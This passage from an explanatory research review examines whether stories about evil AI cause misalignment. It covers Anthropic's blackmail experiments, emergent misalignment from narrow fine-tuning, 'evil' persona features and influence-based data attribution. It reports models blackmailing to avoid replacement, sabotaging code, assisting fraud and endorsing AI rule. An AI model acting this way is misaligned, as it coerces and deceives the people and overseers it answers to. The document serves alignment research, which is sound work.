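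To see whether the gains would last through reinforcement learning, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a Haiku-class model. One trained only on general chat and task data. The other three trained first on documents about the constitution, then on general data, harmlessness examples or questions about the model's values. The versions that behaved better before reinforcement learning continued to do so throughout it. Since the reinforcement learning also aimed at harmlessness, the result doesn't show that the gains would survive if only success at a task were rewarded.

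### Why a remedy doesn't reveal the cause

Anthropic tested remedies for the misaligned behavior, but its account of where the behavior came from is an inference. A remedy's effect is the difference between training with it and training without it, and that difference can be the same whatever caused the behavior. Training on stories about good AIs could therefore reduce the behavior even if it doesn't work by cancelling the effect of stories about bad ones.

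A simple calculation illustrates this. Suppose three sources add to the log-odds of blackmail: stories about evil AIs ($a$), stories about desperate people ($b$) and reinforcement learning ($c$). A rate of 65% corresponds to

$$a+b+c=\ln\frac{0.65}{0.35}=0.62$$

and a rate of 19% corresponds to −1.45. The documents and stories therefore lowered the log-odds by 2.07. This is equally consistent with $a=0.62$ and the others zero, or with $c=0.62$ and the others zero. To measure $a$, someone would have to remove the stories about evil AIs.

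In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) made models misaligned by fine-tuning them on harmful responses to one kind of task, such as critiquing or summarizing text, so the cause was known. They then fine-tuned the models on good responses, sometimes to a different task. Most of these repairs brought the rate of misaligned answers close to zero, whichever task had caused the problem. So if fine-tuning on good summaries repairs a model, a developer can't infer from this alone that the misalignment came from bad summaries.

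Fine-tuning can suppress a behavior that began in pretraining, and training a base model on additional documents can counteract behavior that later reinforcement learning would otherwise produce.

### Criticism of Anthropic's account

The LessWrong forum post *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* argues that the social media claim went well beyond the research. "Hyperstition" here is the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps bring it about. The post's author accepts that pretraining affects how models behave but sees no proof that text about evil AI is responsible. The author notes that the ethical advice worked better than the stories, and suggests two other explanations that fit the results. Claude may have been continuing a plot it knew from stories about people, with itself as the disgruntled employee, or reinforcement learning may have given it a weak drive for power.

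The author also worries that critics may get the blame. If their warnings cause misalignment, people may feel pressure to stop writing them, even though the company chose to train on that text. Futurism likewise read the announcement as Anthropic blaming the internet at large.

In the comments, one defender of the research distinguished why Claude blackmails from how to stop it. The commenter argued that the stories make Anthropic's explanation more plausible because they show that expectations from pretraining can affect behavior after standard fine-tuning. The advice worked better, which shows how to fix the behavior but provides little evidence about its cause. The commenter agreed that the research doesn't prove that stories about evil AIs were responsible, and thought the contrived scenario probably mattered a lot too.

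Anthropic seems to have a reasonable case that its safety training left a gap, a weaker case that pretraining rather than capability training filled it, and very little evidence that the text responsible was specifically about evil AIs. Other research adds only slight support. Science fiction ranked highly in the influence search for the shutdown reply, but nobody removed those stories and retrained the model. In their filtering experiment, Tice and colleagues found only a modest effect after fine-tuning, and their models were far too small for the blackmail test.

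The explanation may also not extend to other failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models mislabeling, sabotaging code, assisting fraud and coaching whistleblowers, and the last of these is not a standard plot in stories about evil machines.

### What would settle the blackmail case

A direct test would pretrain one model on ordinary text, a second without stories about hostile AIs, and a third without stories about people who resort to blackmail. Text of similar length and style would replace the removed stories. All three models would then receive the same fine-tuning, once with and once without capability-focused reinforcement learning. If Anthropic is right, the second model should blackmail much less than the first, with or without that reinforcement learning. If blackmail drops more in the third model, stories about human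 blackmail contribute more to the behavior than stories about hostile AIs do. If blackmail is common only after capability training, the second hypothesis regains support.

Two tests would require no new pretraining. A developer could run the scenario on checkpoints saved throughout the original fine-tuning, including after each kind of reinforcement learning, to see when the blackmail rate rises. Researchers could also rewrite the scenario so that the model plays a human employee who is about to be fired. If it blackmails just as often in that role, expectations about AIs can't explain much of the behavior.

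### A narrow flaw that spreads

Fine-tuning clearly triggers emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025, in models fine-tuned to write insecure code. Askin and colleagues recount that such a model could endorse rule by AI, extremist politics and misogyny, though the code mentioned none of these. Other researchers later produced the effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and other narrow datasets.

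Two controls show that the harmful content matters. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reports that harmless versions of the same datasets have no comparable effect. The effect also disappears when the prompts explain that the insecure code is for teaching. The code is the same in both cases, so the model must be learning something about why an assistant would write it.

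One explanation is that the model already has a representation of a harmful character, and acting as this character is an easy way to fit the narrow data. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such a representation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. According to Paulo and colleagues' summary, strengthening features related to an "evil" character made models more misaligned, and weakening them reduced the misalignment but did not remove it completely.

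*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) adds that OpenAI's researchers computed these features from a pretrained model, which suggests that the representation existed before the narrow fine-tuning. This doesn't identify the documents that created the representation, or establish that the effect would be weaker without it.

The main alternative is that narrow fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training, so the model returns to less restrained behavior. Erosion can't be the full explanation if emergent misalignment also occurs in pretrained models, which have no safety training to lose. Zhang and colleagues cite a later report by Betley and colleagues suggesting that it does. But one result from Zhang and colleagues fits the erosion explanation. They fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, using either the most upvoted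 or most downvoted answer to each question. Both sets caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. Because people wrote these answers, hidden traces of a teacher model can't explain the effect.

### Comparing the corrupted model with its pretrained version

If a narrowly fine-tuned model were simply returning to its pretrained behavior, it should give harmful answers to the same questions as the pretrained model. Zhang and colleagues tested this by scoring the harmlessness of both models' answers to each question.

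| Questions | Fine-tuned models compared | Average correlation | Share of models with a significant correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 from the original study | 16 | 0.28 | 0% |
| 320 about harmful subjects | 7 | 0.30 | 86% |
| 1,414 typical user questions | 5 | 0.30 | 60% |

A correlation of 0.30 means that the pretrained model's scores account for only 9% of the variation between questions in the fine-tuned model's scores. A simple statistical model predicted more of this variation, 20% to 50%, from the pretrained model's internal activity on the question alone. Activity in the instruction-tuned model, before the narrow fine-tuning, predicted the scores about as well.

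The scores are therefore poor evidence of a simple return to pretrained behavior. They are less informative about a harmful character, because a pretrained model can continue text in many voices and its average answer reveals little about any one of them. Zhang and colleagues also point out that fine-tuning the same model on different narrow datasets produces different patterns of harmful answers, so the fine-tuning data must affect the form misalignment takes as well as whether it occurs.

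### Finding the examples that matter

Paulo and colleagues asked which bad examples contribute most to misalignment. They fine-tuned the SFT version of Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Afterward, about 45% of the model's answers to broad test questions were misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the examples and repeated the training with 12 combinations of random starting weights and data order.

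| Examples removed (20%) | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None, or a random selection | About 45% |
| Highest influence scores | About 40% |
| Lowest influence scores | Almost 55% |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard, a safety classifier | About 47% |

Removing the examples that WildGuard rated most harmful made no significant difference. A judge did work much better than EK-FAC in Rosser and Lee's test on known bad data, but half of their data was harmless, so recognizing the bad half was enough. Here the methods had to rank examples that were all bad.

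Training only on the lowest-scoring fifth of examples still produced a misaligned model. That model also learned the narrow task less thoroughly, giving bad career advice in just under 80% of cases instead of about 95%. Some differences in influence may therefore reflect how well an example teaches that task.

The finding most relevant to dividing credit between pretraining and fine-tuning is that influential examples differ between models. Paulo and colleagues repeated the test on models from the Qwen and Llama families. Scores computed on one model helped to filter data for another, but less well than the second model's own scores. The effect of a piece of bad advice therefore depends on the model's previous training. These models differ in size, architecture and earlier fine-tuning as well as pretraining data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of pretraining data.

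### Attributing a trait instead of an answer

An ordinary influence function starts from a particular answer, and the examples it ranks highly may share only that answer's subject. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, start from a trait instead. They represent the trait as a direction $v$ in the network's internal activity, found with a probe or a sparse autoencoder. If $a(x,\theta)$ is the activity on test input $x$ at one layer, the behavior to be explained is

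$$f_v(\theta) = v^{\top}a(x,\theta)$$

Concept Influence replaces $f$ with $f_v$ in the ordinary influence formula. A high score then means that giving example $z$ more weight would make the trait's direction more active, whatever words the answer contains.

In one comparison, Kowal and colleagues used a reply about violent revenge that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws, and grouped the training data by the features active in each example. The ordinary influence function ranked groups about legal terms, tax relief and food highly. Concept Influence ranked groups about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime highly, and most of the influence came from the deliberately harmful examples. This comparison covers only one reply, so the retraining tests are stronger evidence.

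In those tests, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half had one kind of flaw: offensive opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mathematical mistakes. They removed the highest- or lowest-ranked examples, retrained the model, and had a language model rate its answers for "evil" from 0 to 100. Concept Influence changed the ratings more than ordinary influence functions did on all four datasets, although they call the two methods comparable in the abstract. With insecure code, training on the full dataset gave a rating of about 1, while training on a small, highly ranked part of it gave about 10.

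Not counting the curvature calculation, the method took about 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, as long as an ordinary influence function. A much simpler score, $v^{\top}a(z)$, which works like Rosser and Lee's probe, took 57 seconds. It worked well when the training data resembled the test questions but sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes. Those mistakes don't look evil, so finding them requires an estimate of what training on them would do.

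But the simple score did best on ordinary data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations. Training on all the data raised the model's score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67 and its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the simple score ranked safest gave the same benchmark score with an evil rating of 0.8.

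All these experiments ranked fine-tuning examples, so they can identify the data that activates a harmful trait but not the pretraining documents that taught the model to represent it.

### Changing pretraining before the narrow fine-tuning

Few experiments have varied the pretraining data before fine-tuning. In the one by Tice and colleagues, even the model pretrained on almost no text about AI became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. Stories about evil machines are therefore not necessary for emergent misalignment, at least in models of that size. The filtered corpus still contained plenty of text about cruel and reckless people, so the result doesn't rule out that the misalignment came from a harmful character learned in pretraining.

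Askin and colleagues had more control because they used an artificial language. They pretrained a small GPT-2 model on several tasks, each with two valid kinds of answer. They fine-tuned it to give the first kind everywhere, then to give the second kind on one task in one subject area. The model also began giving the second kind on other tasks and in other subject areas. This spread was wider from tasks the model had learned well and, for a hard task, when pretraining had included more answers of the second kind.

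This is direct evidence that pretraining data can affect how far a narrow change spreads. But neither kind of answer was harmful, and the artificial language had no characters. A narrow change can evidently spread broadly when a model has learned two consistent ways of answering, so broad spread alone doesn't prove that a language model has adopted an evil character.

To settle the question for language models, researchers would need to pretrain models on corpora that differ in how often people give harmful advice or act with malice. They would then give each base model the same narrow fine-tuning, both with and without safety training beforehand, until it gave bad advice equally often in the narrow domain. If the broad misalignment were weaker in models that had seen less malice, pretraining would be part of the cause. If it depended mainly on whether safety training had come first, erosion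 of that training would be the better explanation.

Malice is much harder to filter out than text about AI, because it appears in novels, news and history. Concept Influence could help researchers choose which documents to remove. They could take the direction for the harmful trait, compute each pretraining document's gradient at the base model, and use a multi-stage method to trace the document's effect through fine-tuning. To test whether the ranking had found a cause, they could repeat pretraining and fine-tuning twice, once without the highest-ranked documents and once without an equal number of random ones.
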